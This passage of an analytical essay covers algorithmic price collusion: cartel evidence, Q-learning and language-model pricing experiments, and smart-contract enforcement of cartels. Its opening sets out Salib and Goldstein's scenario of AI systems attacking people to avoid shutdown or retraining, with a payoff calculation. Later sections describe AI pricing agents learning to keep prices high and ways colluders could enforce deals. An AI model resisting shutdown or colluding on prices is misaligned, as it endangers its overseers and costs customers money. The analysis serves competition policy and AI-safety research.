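All these rules assume that a contract made by an AI agent belongs to some person or firm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving some AI systems the right to make and enforce contracts, own property and sue for damage on their own behalf.

Salib and Goldstein consider future AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. Without rights, such a system would expect people to switch it off or retrain it when they chose, and people would fear that it might act against them first. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gains by attacking, whatever the other does. With contract rights, people and AI systems could repeatedly make small, mutually beneficial deals, and the prospect of further trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

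This argument relies on patience. Suppose trade with people is worth 1 a day to an AI system, and a successful attack would bring it a one-time gain of 20 but end all trade. The system refrains from attacking only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 20, so its discount factor δ must be at least about 0.95. A system with a δ of 0 would attack for any gain that day. Developers who shorten an AI system's horizon to prevent cartels would therefore remove the incentive that this proposal depends on. However, a myopic system may be less dangerous in the first place, because it has no reason to prepare an attack that pays off later.

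Another objection to letting AI systems hold their own contracts is that a firm might give a system little money, let it sign risky deals and leave the other parties to sue a system that couldn't pay. Air Canada's argument, which the tribunal rejected, would then have some force. Lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, but the problem doesn't arise while the principal remains responsible. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, the guide to the Model Law treats automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality.

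### Cartels that could write everything down

Refusing to enforce cartel contracts prevents collusion only if cartels need someone to enforce them. Countries that once allowed cartels provide some evidence. Finland's first competition law, in 1958, set up an authority to register cartels, which remained legal until 1993 except for some forms of bid rigging. In *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018) studied the 898 cartels on the register.

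These cartels could put their terms in writing, but they apparently rarely used the courts. Former officials whom Hyytinen and colleagues interviewed could recall only one lawsuit, in the early 1980s, in which a court awarded damages for breach of a cartel contract. The case led to a 1988 law that voided sanctions in cartel contracts. Before then, a member couldn't be sure how a court would rule, and suing risked provoking a change in the law. Some contracts provided for private arbitration, but arbitration is confidential, so the researchers couldn't establish how often members used it.

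The cartels nevertheless formed in large numbers and probably raised prices. In a subsample, Hyytinen and colleagues found that industries more likely to have a cartel also had larger margins between price and cost. This suggests that patient firms didn't need dependable courts to collude, though the correlation doesn't prove that the cartels caused the higher margins.

Hyytinen and colleagues think the same was true of American export cartels, which an act of 1918 had made legal. In the economist Andrew Dick's data on these cartels from 1918 to 1965, 57 per cent used a joint foreign sales office or agent. An office that makes all the sales works like a mediator, because the members can't undercut one another on sales they don't make themselves.

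In Austria, by contrast, legal cartels could enforce their contracts in court. Hyytinen and colleagues compared their data with a study of 80 Austrian cartels by Nikolaus Fink and colleagues, and with data on 81 illegal international cartels from Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow. The percentages show how many cartels had each feature:

| Feature | Austria: legal, with court enforcement | Finland: legal, mostly without it | International: illegal |
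|---|---|---|---|
| Members monitor each other | 58% | 24% | 79% |
| Fines for breach | 64% | 15% | – |
| Expulsion for breach | 38% | 27% | – |
| Procedure for disputes | 80% | 62% | – |

The Finnish figures come from the contracts of 108 nationwide manufacturing cartels, which the researchers read in detail. Fines were about four times as common in Austria as in Finland, which is what one would expect if firms agree on fines mainly when courts will enforce them.

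The comparison has several weaknesses. Austrian cartels registered through law firms that used a standard template, so lawyers may have included fines routinely. The Austrian contracts date from 1976 to 2006, while the Finnish sample takes the first cartel registered in each industry and so leans towards earlier years. The figure for illegal cartels is even harder to compare because it comes from cartels that the authorities caught. Hyytinen and colleagues warn that comparisons between such studies can be misleading because definitions and legal settings differ.

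Some Finnish cartel agreements included fines, usually a percentage of sales or a similar measure. Fines were much more common among cartels that set sales or production quotas, which are hard to check, than among cartels that only fixed prices. Quota cartels also relied more on monitoring. The plywood cartel, for example, required its members to report sales, deliveries and production twice a month, with an auditor's certificate twice a year.

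In manufacturing, however, 53 per cent of the cartels only divided up the market, and most of these had agreed to specialise in different products or not to compete. They typically had two members. If one firm starts selling a product it had agreed to leave to the other, the other can often see this and respond, so it has little need for a court.

A 2006 survey by Levenstein and Suslow put the average life of a cartel at about five years, across studies that covered both legal and illegal cartels. Comparisons between the two kinds are distorted because researchers mostly know about the illegal cartels that were caught. Suppose half of all cartels are fragile, with a 40 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and half are sturdy, with a 10 per cent chance. If cartels are illegal, each also has a separate 10 per cent chance of being caught each year.

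| | Fragile | Sturdy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life if legal | 2.5 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| Life if illegal | 2 years | 5 years | 3.5 years |
| Share of illegal cartels caught | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Average life of those caught | 2 years | 5 years | 4.1 years |

A researcher would see legal cartels lasting 6.3 years and illegal ones 4.1. This example has no court enforcement, so the gap comes entirely from detection. The 4.1-year figure also overstates how long a typical illegal cartel lasts, because stable cartels are more likely to survive until someone catches them.

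The firms in these studies were presumably all patient, and patient firms can enforce an agreement by threatening a price war instead of going to court. The Finnish evidence therefore suggests that voiding patient firms' contracts does little harm to their cartels. Sellers with δ of 0 cannot rely on that threat, so in theory voiding their contracts should hurt them much more, but no historical cartel shows how they would behave.

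### Agreements that help and harm at once

Some of the Finnish contracts combined a benefit and a restraint in the same clause. Under the plastic pipe cartel's agreement, the factory closest to a customer was supposed to deliver the order. This reduced transport but also gave each factory its local customers. Of the 108 contracts the researchers read closely, 28 per cent included technology sharing.

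Suppose two pipe makers together sell 100 units and agree to deliver each order from the nearest factory, which saves 2 per unit. If the agreement ends their rivalry and the price rises by 3, the firms gain 500 while their customers pay 300 more. The agreement would fail Article 101's test because consumers get no share of the benefit. If competition from other pipe makers instead led the price to fall by 1, customers would save 100 and the agreement might pass, provided that the firms couldn't get the same saving with a milder restriction. Because the contract is identical in both cases, a court can distinguish them only by studying the market.

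Regulators can simplify some of these cases by setting thresholds. The European Commission exempts certain specialisation agreements if the parties' combined market share is no more than 20 per cent and they don't fix prices or share out customers. A platform could check the market shares automatically if it had reliable sales figures and knew which products compete.

Agents could propose such agreements far faster than lawyers could study them, which makes the sorting harder. Suppose a platform receives a million proposals a day and one in a thousand is harmful. Its screening program catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would flag 950 harmful agreements and 19,980 harmless ones, so more than 95 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Having a person review each flagged agreement for ten minutes would take about 3,500 hours a day. Refusing them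 all would avoid that work but block nearly 20,000 harmless agreements.

A platform could instead refuse a short list of terms outright, such as any term that sets a competitor's prices, and automatically enforce agreements in a safe category. It would hold the rest for human review. A myopic agent wouldn't wait for the result, so its principal would have to get approval for a whole type of agreement before the agent started work.

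A court can often strike out the illegal clause and enforce the rest of a contract, and this works better when the sellers are myopic. Between patient sellers, the remaining clauses can still support a high price because each seller fears losing the whole relationship, as with the joint delivery service in the earlier example. Sellers with δ of 0 don't have that fear, so removing the price clause also removes their incentive to keep the price high.

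### Parallel prices without an agreement

Sellers who collude tacitly have no agreement that a court could void, and they may not have broken US law, because the Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Chassang and Ortner explain that successful cases have in practice needed evidence that the firms communicated, although the Act doesn't state this requirement and courts sometimes accept other circumstances as signs of an agreement. European law also covers looser "concerted practices", but it lets a firm adapt to what its competitors do.

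Before the Supreme Court decided *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs could sometimes use suspicious price patterns to persuade a court to hear a case, then use the court's powers to obtain the firms' internal documents. Now they must first allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. The rule protects firms from expensive, baseless lawsuits, but it makes hidden agreements harder to uncover.

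Competitors can form an illegal agreement by communicating, even if they sign nothing. In a 1939 case, a cinema operator had sent film distributors a letter demanding restrictions on competing cinemas. The letter named all the recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the same demand. The Supreme Court held that accepting such an invitation, knowing that it called for joint action, was enough for a conspiracy. A court could reason the same way if one pricing agent messaged its rivals to propose higher prices and they accepted, and the agents' logs might provide the evidence. There would be no such message if the agents only reacted to posted prices.

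A practical reason not to ban parallel pricing as such is that a court would find it hard to write an order that forbade harmful responses to rivals' prices and allowed useful ones. Any sensible seller takes its rivals' prices into account, and competition law is meant to encourage sellers to cut their prices to match a competitor. When prices look too high but there is no evidence of a conspiracy, Chassang and Ortner suggest other remedies, such as encouraging new firms to enter the market.

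The gap in the law has perhaps mattered less because people find tacit collusion difficult. Chassang and Ortner point out that failed attempts to coordinate are expensive, and that laboratory experiments show how much cooperation depends on communication. They worry that pricing software may be better at tacit collusion than people are. Laws on pricing software that rivals share can close part of the gap. Cartels that do make agreements may be able to do without the courts, because a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) carries out its terms even if no court would enforce them, as Thibault Schrepel explains in the Network Law Review.

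An enforcer's refusal makes no difference to sellers that have no agreement to enforce. For these sellers, the proposal relies entirely on the agents' short horizons to prevent collusion, which assumes that collusion without an enforcer requires patience.

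## Whether short-horizon pricing agents still reach high prices

The best-known evidence that pricing software needs patience to collude comes from an experiment by the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, published in 2020. Two simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Each seller keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two might have charged yesterday and a column for every price it could charge today. Each cell holds an estimate of that price's value, which is today's profit plus the discount factor δ times the best estimate in tomorrow's row. After each round, the seller moves the estimate for the price it charged part of the way towards that sum, calculated with the profit it just earned. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and it tries random prices less often as training goes on.

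In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, sellers with a discount factor δ of 0.95 settled well above the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, and prices settled on average about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round, the other cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. They interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment, and they found less collusion when both sellers had a lower δ. If this scheme is what keeps prices high, setting δ to 0 should bring them down to the competitive level.

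### Language models told how far ahead to look

Keppo and colleagues tested this on language models by writing the horizon into the prompt. They used the same simulated market, in which the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Most of their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the seller its unit cost, a δ of 0.95 or 0, the plan it had written in the previous round, and up to 100 rounds of its own results and its rival's prices. The sellers did not know the demand formula. A game ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran ten games per condition, and five per condition in a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini:

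| Sellers | DeepSeek model: average price | Against 1.47 | GPT-5-mini: average price | Against 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | +22% | 2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | +10% | 2.00 | +36% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 1.05 | −29% |
| Both patient, one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | +7% | 2.09 | +42% |

With both DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged the most and two myopic sellers the least. The prices of mixed pairs, with one patient and one myopic seller, are harder to explain, because in the theory that Keppo and colleagues set out, sellers can sustain a high price only if both are patient enough. The mixed DeepSeek pairs still charged 10 per cent more than the competitive price, and the mixed GPT-5-mini pairs charged more than a monopolist would.

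One possible reason is that a patient seller can get a myopic one to raise its price without threatening it. Suppose the myopic seller always charges the price that would have been most profitable against the patient seller's price the day before. In this market, if the patient seller raises its price from 1.47 to 1.63, the myopic seller's best reply rises to about 1.54. The patient seller loses some profit on the first day, then earns about 6 per cent more than it did under competition. The myopic seller does even better because its price is now the lower of the two. In the mixed game that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the pattern is similar, but the prices are a little higher than this account predicts, at about 1.65 for the patient seller and 1.60 for the myopic one. If this account is right, short horizons fully protect customers only when every seller is myopic.

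Keppo and colleagues also extend the grim-trigger threshold to a seller that sometimes misses a price cut, multiplying the daily loss by the chance of detection. For the two sellers who share 100 a day, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if a rival notices only half the time. In the experiment, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices held a steady price, and the better-informed seller learned to undercut it slightly.

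More sellers also made high prices harder to reach, but less so than the headline figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues report that patient sellers priced 36 per cent above the competitive level when there were three of them, 11 per cent when there were four and 3 per cent when there were five. They measured all of these against 1.47, which is the competitive price for two. Their demand formula gives a lower competitive price for larger groups:

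| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Difference | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | +22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | +46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | +23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | +15% | 2.10 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price of 2.00, although a language model might also choose that number because it is round. The groups of five never settled on a common price, and the figure for them is the lowest price any seller charged in the last round.

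### Learning that drifts to a high price

The two myopic language models competed, but other myopic sellers can reach high prices while they are learning. Read the payoffs of the data example as profits from pricing, so that two high prices earn 2 each, two low prices earn 1 each, and undercutting earns 3 against 0. Each seller keeps one estimate for each price, with no record of the rival's prices and no weight on the future. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged 15 per cent of the way towards the profit it earned. Both begin with an estimate of 2.00 for the high price and 1.90 for the low one, and then A tries the low price once:

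| Round | A charges | B charges | A's estimates afterwards (high, low) | B's estimates afterwards (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low, as a trial | High | 2.00, 2.07 | 1.70, 1.90 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 2.00, 1.91 | 1.70, 1.77 |
| 3 | High | Low | 1.70, 1.91 | 1.70, 1.95 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 1.70, 1.77 | 1.70, 1.81 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 1.70, 1.65 | 1.70, 1.69 |
| 6 | High | High | 1.75, 1.65 | 1.75, 1.69 |

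From round 6, both sellers keep charging the high price, and their estimates for it climb back towards 2. A price war has lowered both sellers' estimates for the low price far enough that a single later trial by either seller won't restart it. Neither seller has any information that it has a rival, although their behaviour looks like a learned fear of a price war.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) study what they call spontaneous coupling between learners. Each seller's profit depends on both prices, so the errors in the two sellers' estimates move together, and the sellers tend to change price at about the same time. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, describe their result as a failure of experimentation, in which myopic learners that try other prices too rarely can settle on an outcome that isn't competitive.

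The drift in the example would not have happened if, after every round, each seller had also worked out what the price it didn't charge would have earned and updated its estimate for that price. The low price would have earned exactly 1 more than the high one in every round, whatever the rival did, so its estimate would have ended up 1 higher and both sellers would have charged it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that in experiments by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), this change brought myopic learners down to the competitive price, so the high prices had come from the learners' failure to evaluate prices they didn't charge. A developer that trains agents in a simulated market can calculate the profit from prices the agent didn't charge, but a seller learning in a real market would need a good model of demand and would have to know its rival's current price.

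### Sellers with no memory

Bandit algorithms are among the simplest programs a seller could use. They track the average profit from each price and balance charging the best one so far against trying the others. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) study pairs of these algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms don't observe the rival's price, so they can't retaliate against a price cut or reward the rival for keeping its price high.

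The high price looks better to such a seller if the two sellers happen to choose the same price often enough. With the payoffs above, suppose B charges the high price on a share h of the days when A does, and the low price on a share l of the days when A does. A's average profit is 2h from the high price and 3 − 2l from the low price, so the high price looks better if h + l is above 1.5. When the sellers choose independently, h and l add up to 1, and both learn to charge the low price. Anything that makes their prices tend to rise and fall together raises the sum.

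Douglas and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how randomly the programs explore. Programs that always keep a fixed chance of picking a price at random never learn to collude in the long run, while identical programs with no randomness always do. Identical programs with the same history choose the same price every time, so each only ever earns 2 from the high price or 1 from the low one, and never learns that undercutting would earn 3. UCB (upper confidence bound), a widely used program, is random only in breaking ties. It picks the price with the highest average profit plus a bonus for prices it has seldom tried. Two copies with the same settings still end up at the high price, even if they break ties differently at the start.

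Programs that explore at random early on and then stop may settle on either high or low prices. If both sellers choose prices at random for a fixed trial period and then commit to whichever did better, the chance of collusion is one in four after a single round and falls exponentially as the trial gets longer. If they reduce their random choices gradually instead, the result depends on the payoffs. When the reduction is slow, a rough rule is that both sellers settle on the high price if the profit when both charge the low price is less than a quarter of the profit when both charge the high one. In the data example it is half, so the sellers will usually compete. The two sellers who share a monopoly profit of 100 earn nothing in a price war, so they will usually collude. Fierce competition early on makes collusion more likely, because both sellers learn that the low price earns little.

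Programs that never stop picking random prices always end in competition, but firms have little reason to choose them, because they keep charging some prices that past results suggest are worse. Differences between the sellers can reduce collusion but don't reliably prevent it. When Douglas and colleagues gave two UCB sellers different exploration settings, 41 per cent of 73,000 simulated games still ended in collusion. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38 per cent of 71,000 games did.

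In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) tested several bandit programs in markets with three forms of demand, and most settled at or near the competitive price. High prices lasted only when a few sellers all ran the same version of UCB or Q-learning. With UCB, the effect was much weaker when there were more than three sellers, and mixing different programs quickly brought prices back to the competitive level.

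Both papers find that copies of UCB collude and that constant random exploration prevents it. They differ on how different sellers must be to stop colluding, perhaps because the unequal sellers of Douglas and colleagues still ran the same kind of program and had only two prices to choose from. When Douglas and colleagues tested 100 possible prices, UCB sellers learned to charge the highest price when demand was steady and lower prices when it was noisy. How often memoryless programs would raise prices in practice therefore depends largely on how similar rival sellers' software is and how noisy their sales are, and hardly at all on the programs' horizon.

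### Two myopic firms that misread each other

To rule out the ordinary channels for collusion, Cho and Williams study two firms that don't communicate, have no agreement, can't punish each other and maximise only current profit. Prices still repeatedly rise to about the monopoly level and fall back.

Each firm uses two rough models of its rival and gives each a weight. In one, the rival's price is constant, and in the other, it moves in line with the firm's own price. The firm estimates both from past prices and sets the price that is best for today, given the weights, plus a small random error.

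Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If each firm thinks its rival's price is fixed, both charge the competitive price of 4. If each thinks the rival will match half of any price rise, it expects to lose fewer sales by raising its price, and both charge 4.8. If each thinks the rival will match the whole rise, both charge the monopoly price of 6.

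The two firms' random errors are usually uncorrelated, so neither firm sees evidence that its rival matches its price changes. Occasionally the errors happen to move together for a while. Each firm then infers that its rival tends to follow, and raises its price. Because both do this at the same time, the data seem to confirm the inference, and prices climb quickly. Near the monopoly price this feedback stops, the errors become uncorrelated again, and prices drift back down, often because the firms undercut each other.

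To an outside observer, the fall in prices looks like a cartel breaking up in a price war, but no firm is punishing another. The competitive price is the only stable one. Episodes of high prices don't occur when firms always treat the rival's price as fixed, and they disappear as the number of firms grows. Where they do occur, average prices and profits are above the competitive level, even though the firms have a discount factor (δ) of 0.

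### High prices from a fixed rule

The usual explanation for why sellers don't undercut a high price is that their rivals would retaliate. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a seller can also keep prices high with a rule that ignores its rival.

In their model, one seller first installs a no-regret program, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned. The other seller then chooses its own pricing rule, knowing about the program. Suppose buyers will pay up to 100, the cheaper seller gets all the sales and production costs nothing. The second seller tosses a coin each day and charges 45 or 100. A price just below 45 would let the first seller sell every day and earn about 44. A price just below 100 would let it sell only half the time, but earn nearly 50 a day on average.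 The no-regret program therefore learns to charge about 99. The second seller sells only on the days it charges 45, and earns 22.5 a day on average. Buyers pay about 72 on average, where competition would have brought the price close to zero.

The second seller can't threaten the first by setting prices at random, because those prices don't depend on what the first seller does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by picking prices at random, both sellers get a fixed share of what a monopolist would earn. The proven share is small, but their numerical results suggest that buyers can pay at least 74 per cent of the monopoly price.

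An agent with δ of 0 that chose its price each day would not follow the second seller's rule. When its rival charges 99, it would charge 98 and earn 98 that day. So someone who looks further ahead has to choose the rule and leave it in place. A firm that kept whichever program earned most over a quarter could do this even if every program it compared was myopic or, like the coin toss, had no aims.

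Prices stay competitive if both sellers' programs meet a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means that neither program could have done better by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. In the simple market where the cheaper seller takes every sale, prices also stay competitive if both sellers use common no-regret programs that favour whichever price has done best on average. In either case, a regulator would have to check both sellers, because if only one uses such a program, the other may be able to push prices up.

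### Whether the learned punishment is real

These results show that a short horizon prevents high prices that sellers maintain because they expect retaliation, since a seller with δ of 0 will undercut anyway. It does not prevent high prices that result from estimates that drift together, programs that never test a price cut, or a fixed rule that a firm chose in advance. It therefore matters which group the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues belong to, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that economists have put them in the wrong group.

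They trained their 1,024 pairs with a δ of 0.95, then turned learning off and examined the finished programs. As in the original result, after a forced price cut the rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their earlier prices in 98 per cent of pairs. But when the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival again cut its price, in 960 pairs, before both returned to their earlier prices. Others had already found this reaction to price rises. A seller trying to protect a high price would have little reason to punish a rival for charging more.

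The return to high prices also turned out to be weak evidence of punishment. Each program's choice depends only on the two prices from the previous round, and 15 possible prices give 225 combinations, so two finished programs must eventually repeat themselves from any starting point. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same repeating prices, so the programs would have returned to them after any disturbance. Tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though more slowly.

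Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then matched the trained sellers with a scripted rival that followed grim trigger, starting from the high price. Sellers that had learned that undercutting brings punishment should not have undercut this rival, but 77 per cent did so within four rounds. When the researchers paired sellers that had trained with different partners, average prices fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The high prices depended on sellers staying with the partners they had trained with.

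Finally, the researchers tested whether undercutting was profitable. A single price cut followed by a return to the old behaviour lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, as in the original experiment. But because the rival's program was fixed, the researchers could also calculate the best possible sequence of prices against it. That sequence raised a seller's long-run profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and in all but one pair at least one seller could have gained. The researchers conclude that prices stay high because the sellers stop exploring before they find a profitable way to cut them.

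In a paper that predates this audit, Calvano and colleagues argue that this kind of collusion is genuine and differs from the high prices that sellers reach merely because they started with overoptimistic estimates. They cite how sellers respond to price cuts and how collusion depends on δ. They had also reported in 2020 that in about half of their runs neither seller could do better against the other's strategy, as long as prices stayed on their usual path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept those figures but say that the check behind them covers one price change at a time, while their own covers a whole plan.

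Training time doesn't seem to settle the disagreement. When the researchers retrained five pairs until their choices stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent. Finer price steps weakened collusion, but prices stayed above the competitive level even with 200 possible prices.

The audit doesn't explain why a lower δ reduces collusion, because every seller in it had a δ of 0.95. This reduction is the best remaining argument for genuine punishment. But in Q-learning, δ also determines how much tomorrow's estimates feed into today's, so lowering it changes what the sellers learn and could reduce collusion even if no seller is being deterred. Running the same audit on sellers trained at several values of δ could distinguish between these explanations.

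Sivachandran and Paleja's method for breaking down learned retaliation is consistent with either account. Its penalty would remove a real threat of retaliation, and its invented experiences would supply the price cuts that, if the audit is right, the sellers had stopped trying.

If the audit is right, rotating or retraining sellers should lower prices, at least for a while. Calvano and colleagues found that sellers that kept learning after changing partners rebuilt part of their collusion over tens of thousands of rounds. That would take decades or longer if sellers changed prices daily, but only about a week if they changed them every ten seconds.

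### A horizon in a prompt and a horizon from training

Keppo and colleagues ran the most direct test of the proposal to build short-horizon agents, but they made their agents myopic only by instructing them in the prompt, and they say nobody knows how the models process that instruction. They checked that the DeepSeek model could find the right price for a single round, and its myopic pairs priced almost exactly as the theory predicts.

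Pairs of short-horizon GPT-5-mini agents did not reach high prices. They charged about 1.05, barely above their unit cost of 1. A seller that cared only about immediate profit would have answered a price of 1.05 by charging about 1.33 and more than tripled its profit for that round. The patient pairs charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and would have earned about 40 per cent more if both sellers had lowered their prices to the monopoly level. The model seems to have used the horizon as a general cue for how hard to compete.

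Prompts can change prices, but a change in price after an instruction about the horizon doesn't show that the model now weighs future profits differently. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how, their average price fell to 1.04, almost the same as that of the myopic pairs. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested hardly responded to the stated chance of another round.

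Training with a δ of 0 would shape the model's habits instead of adding a sentence that the firm could later delete. But an agent that learns from immediate profit in a live market is close to the learners of Banchio and Mantegazza, and its prices could drift upwards as theirs do. The models in the experiment couldn't drift in quite that way, because their parameters were fixed while they played and they adapted only by reading the recent history and their own earlier plans.

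The games were also short. The myopic DeepSeek pairs met the stopping rule after about 160 rounds on average, while the Q-learning sellers in the audit trained for two million. A game that short could easily end before one of the occasional price climbs that Cho and Williams describe.

None of these experiments trained a language model on immediate profit alone and then let it keep learning against similar rivals. Farquhar and colleagues' auctions came closest, but their results were inconclusive. A better test would train several groups of agents at different values of δ. Some agents would also learn what they would have earned at prices they didn't charge, and others would not. If agents with δ = 0 priced high only when they had never learned what a price cut would earn, the developer would need to change how they explore.

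## How colluders can obtain enforcement of their own

A developer can reduce high prices caused by poor learning by changing how agents explore. This doesn't help against two sellers that know what undercutting would earn and look for a way to stop each other from doing it. The proposal to build short-horizon agents relies on courts and platforms refusing to enforce such sellers' agreements, so it fails if the sellers can get enforcement elsewhere or create their own.

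### What conditional commitments can do

A shop that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any lower price has made a conditional commitment, because its price depends on what its competitors charge. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) studies a game that two players play only once. Before the game starts, each player may hand its decision to a device, which looks at the other player's device and then chooses an action.

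A payoff is individually rational if it is no lower than the player's floor, the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. Under the theorem, any such game has a set of devices that makes every feasible and individually rational combination of payoffs an equilibrium outcome. The devices are voluntary, so a player can always decline them and play the game directly, without revealing its action in advance to the other player's device.

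The proof works by construction, and the two sellers who can share a monopoly profit of 100 a day show how. Each seller submits three things:

1. a joint plan, which says what both sellers will charge and may leave part of this to chance
2. a number between 0 and 1, picked at random
3. a fallback price

If the two plans are identical, the devices carry out the plan. If they differ, or if either seller declines, each device charges its fallback price. If both sellers submit the plan "we both charge the monopoly price" with a fallback equal to cost, each earns 50. If B submits anything else, A's price drops to cost on the same day and B earns nothing. This calculation doesn't involve the discount factor δ.

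The random numbers allow unequal splits. The devices add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. Suppose the plan gives A all the day's sales if the result is below 0.6, and B all the sales otherwise. If A submits 0.9 and B submits 0.3, the sum is 1.2, the result is 0.2 and A gets the sales. If B had submitted 0.8, the result would have been 0.7 and B would have got the sales. Since B can't see A's number in advance, it can't change its 40 per cent chance of getting the sales. A earns 60 on average and B earns 40.

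Any other division of the 100 is also an equilibrium, and so is the competitive price. In the data example, the devices can make both agents share their data. They can also make both share half the time and B alone share the other half, which gives A 2.5 and B its floor of 1. An earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, compares the result with the folk theorem for repeated games. Devices in a single round support the same payoffs as endless repetition between patient players.

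The theorem does not distinguish good agreements from bad ones, so whoever decides which devices exist has to do so. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a designer might offer a smaller set of devices that leads only to efficient or fair outcomes. With sellers, the designer would have to count the customers' payoffs as well as the players'. The efficient outcomes for the two sellers are those in which they share the full 100, so a filter based only on their payoffs would remove the competitive price and keep the cartel.

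Badly written devices can contradict each other, so some control over them is unavoidable. If two shops each advertise $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each device respond only to the other device's text, and they suggest that the newspaper or a legal body should check that the advertisements lead to definite prices.

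Sellers also have to choose the same plan from an unlimited number. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller who must pick the same contract from a large pile, which is hard to imagine unless they talk first. If sellers talk, their conversation could give a court the evidence it needs of an agreement. A default plan in widely used software would let them coordinate without talking.

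### Smart contracts

Cartel agreements are void, so sellers need something other than a court to enforce them. A smart contract can do this because it is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can easily alter it. Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, imagines four firms that each deposit ten tokens of digital currency with a smart contract, which returns the tokens to members that keep to the agreement and takes more from members that break it. In another scenario, a member that sells at 20 per cent below the agreed price for more than a week automatically loses its place in the cartel.

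The deposits can be small. Suppose each of the two sellers' owners deposits 60 every morning, and in the evening the program returns the money if the seller held the monopoly price and pays it to the rival otherwise. A pricing agent whose daily profit includes any lost deposit earns 50 by holding the price and slightly less than 40 by undercutting, so even an agent with δ of 0 holds the price. Neither owner risks more than 60 at a time.

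Thibault Schrepel and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the smart-contract blockchain Ethereum, argue in *Blockchain Code as Antitrust* (2021) that contract law makes strangers willing to trade by binding both of them, and that code can do the same where the law doesn't reach. The number of deals then rises, and they accept that price-fixing deals could rise too.

However, a smart contract can act only on data that reaches the blockchain, and most prices are set and most sales made elsewhere, so somebody has to run a data feed that reports them. If sellers can email secret discount codes and the feed catches only one in four, the deposit has to exceed 200 instead of 50. If the feed reports once a week, a seller can undercut for seven days before losing the deposit, which then has to exceed 350. An agent with δ of 0 would undercut even then, because the loss comes days later. The scheme therefore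 suits posted prices that a program can read the same day, which are common in online shopping but rare in trade between firms.

Code is also rigid. If costs fall and both sellers would prefer a lower price, the program still fines whichever lowers its price first. Schrepel points out that cartels need to adapt to their markets to survive, and that members can't modify a smart contract as they could an ordinary one. Members could keep part of the agreement off the blockchain, but that part would again depend on trust.

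Payment records are another weakness. A public blockchain permanently records every payment under a string of characters instead of a name. If investigators seize a firm's computers and link the firm to its string, they may find years of its payments. The owner of a private blockchain, which only invited members can use, can delete entries, but members then have to trust the owner not to alter them for its own benefit. In either case, customers and regulators can still see the prices.

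Schrepel also expects fewer cartel members to confess. Competition authorities find many cartels because the first member to confess can escape the fine. He cites figures that link over 90 per cent of the US Justice Department's cartel penalties to such applicants, and up to 80 per cent of the cartel cases that the European Union detects. A member of a private blockchain may see too little of the cartel's records to have anything to offer. Members could also leave automatically, for instance when a rival's sales rise by 30 per cent, a possible sign of cheating. But sales can also jump because a product becomes popular, so the program could break up a cartel in which nobody had cheated. Schrepel isn't very concerned about the loss of confessions, because he thinks smart contracts will themselves end most cartels on a blockchain. Overall, he expects cartels to become more common and more profitable,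 but not necessarily to last longer.

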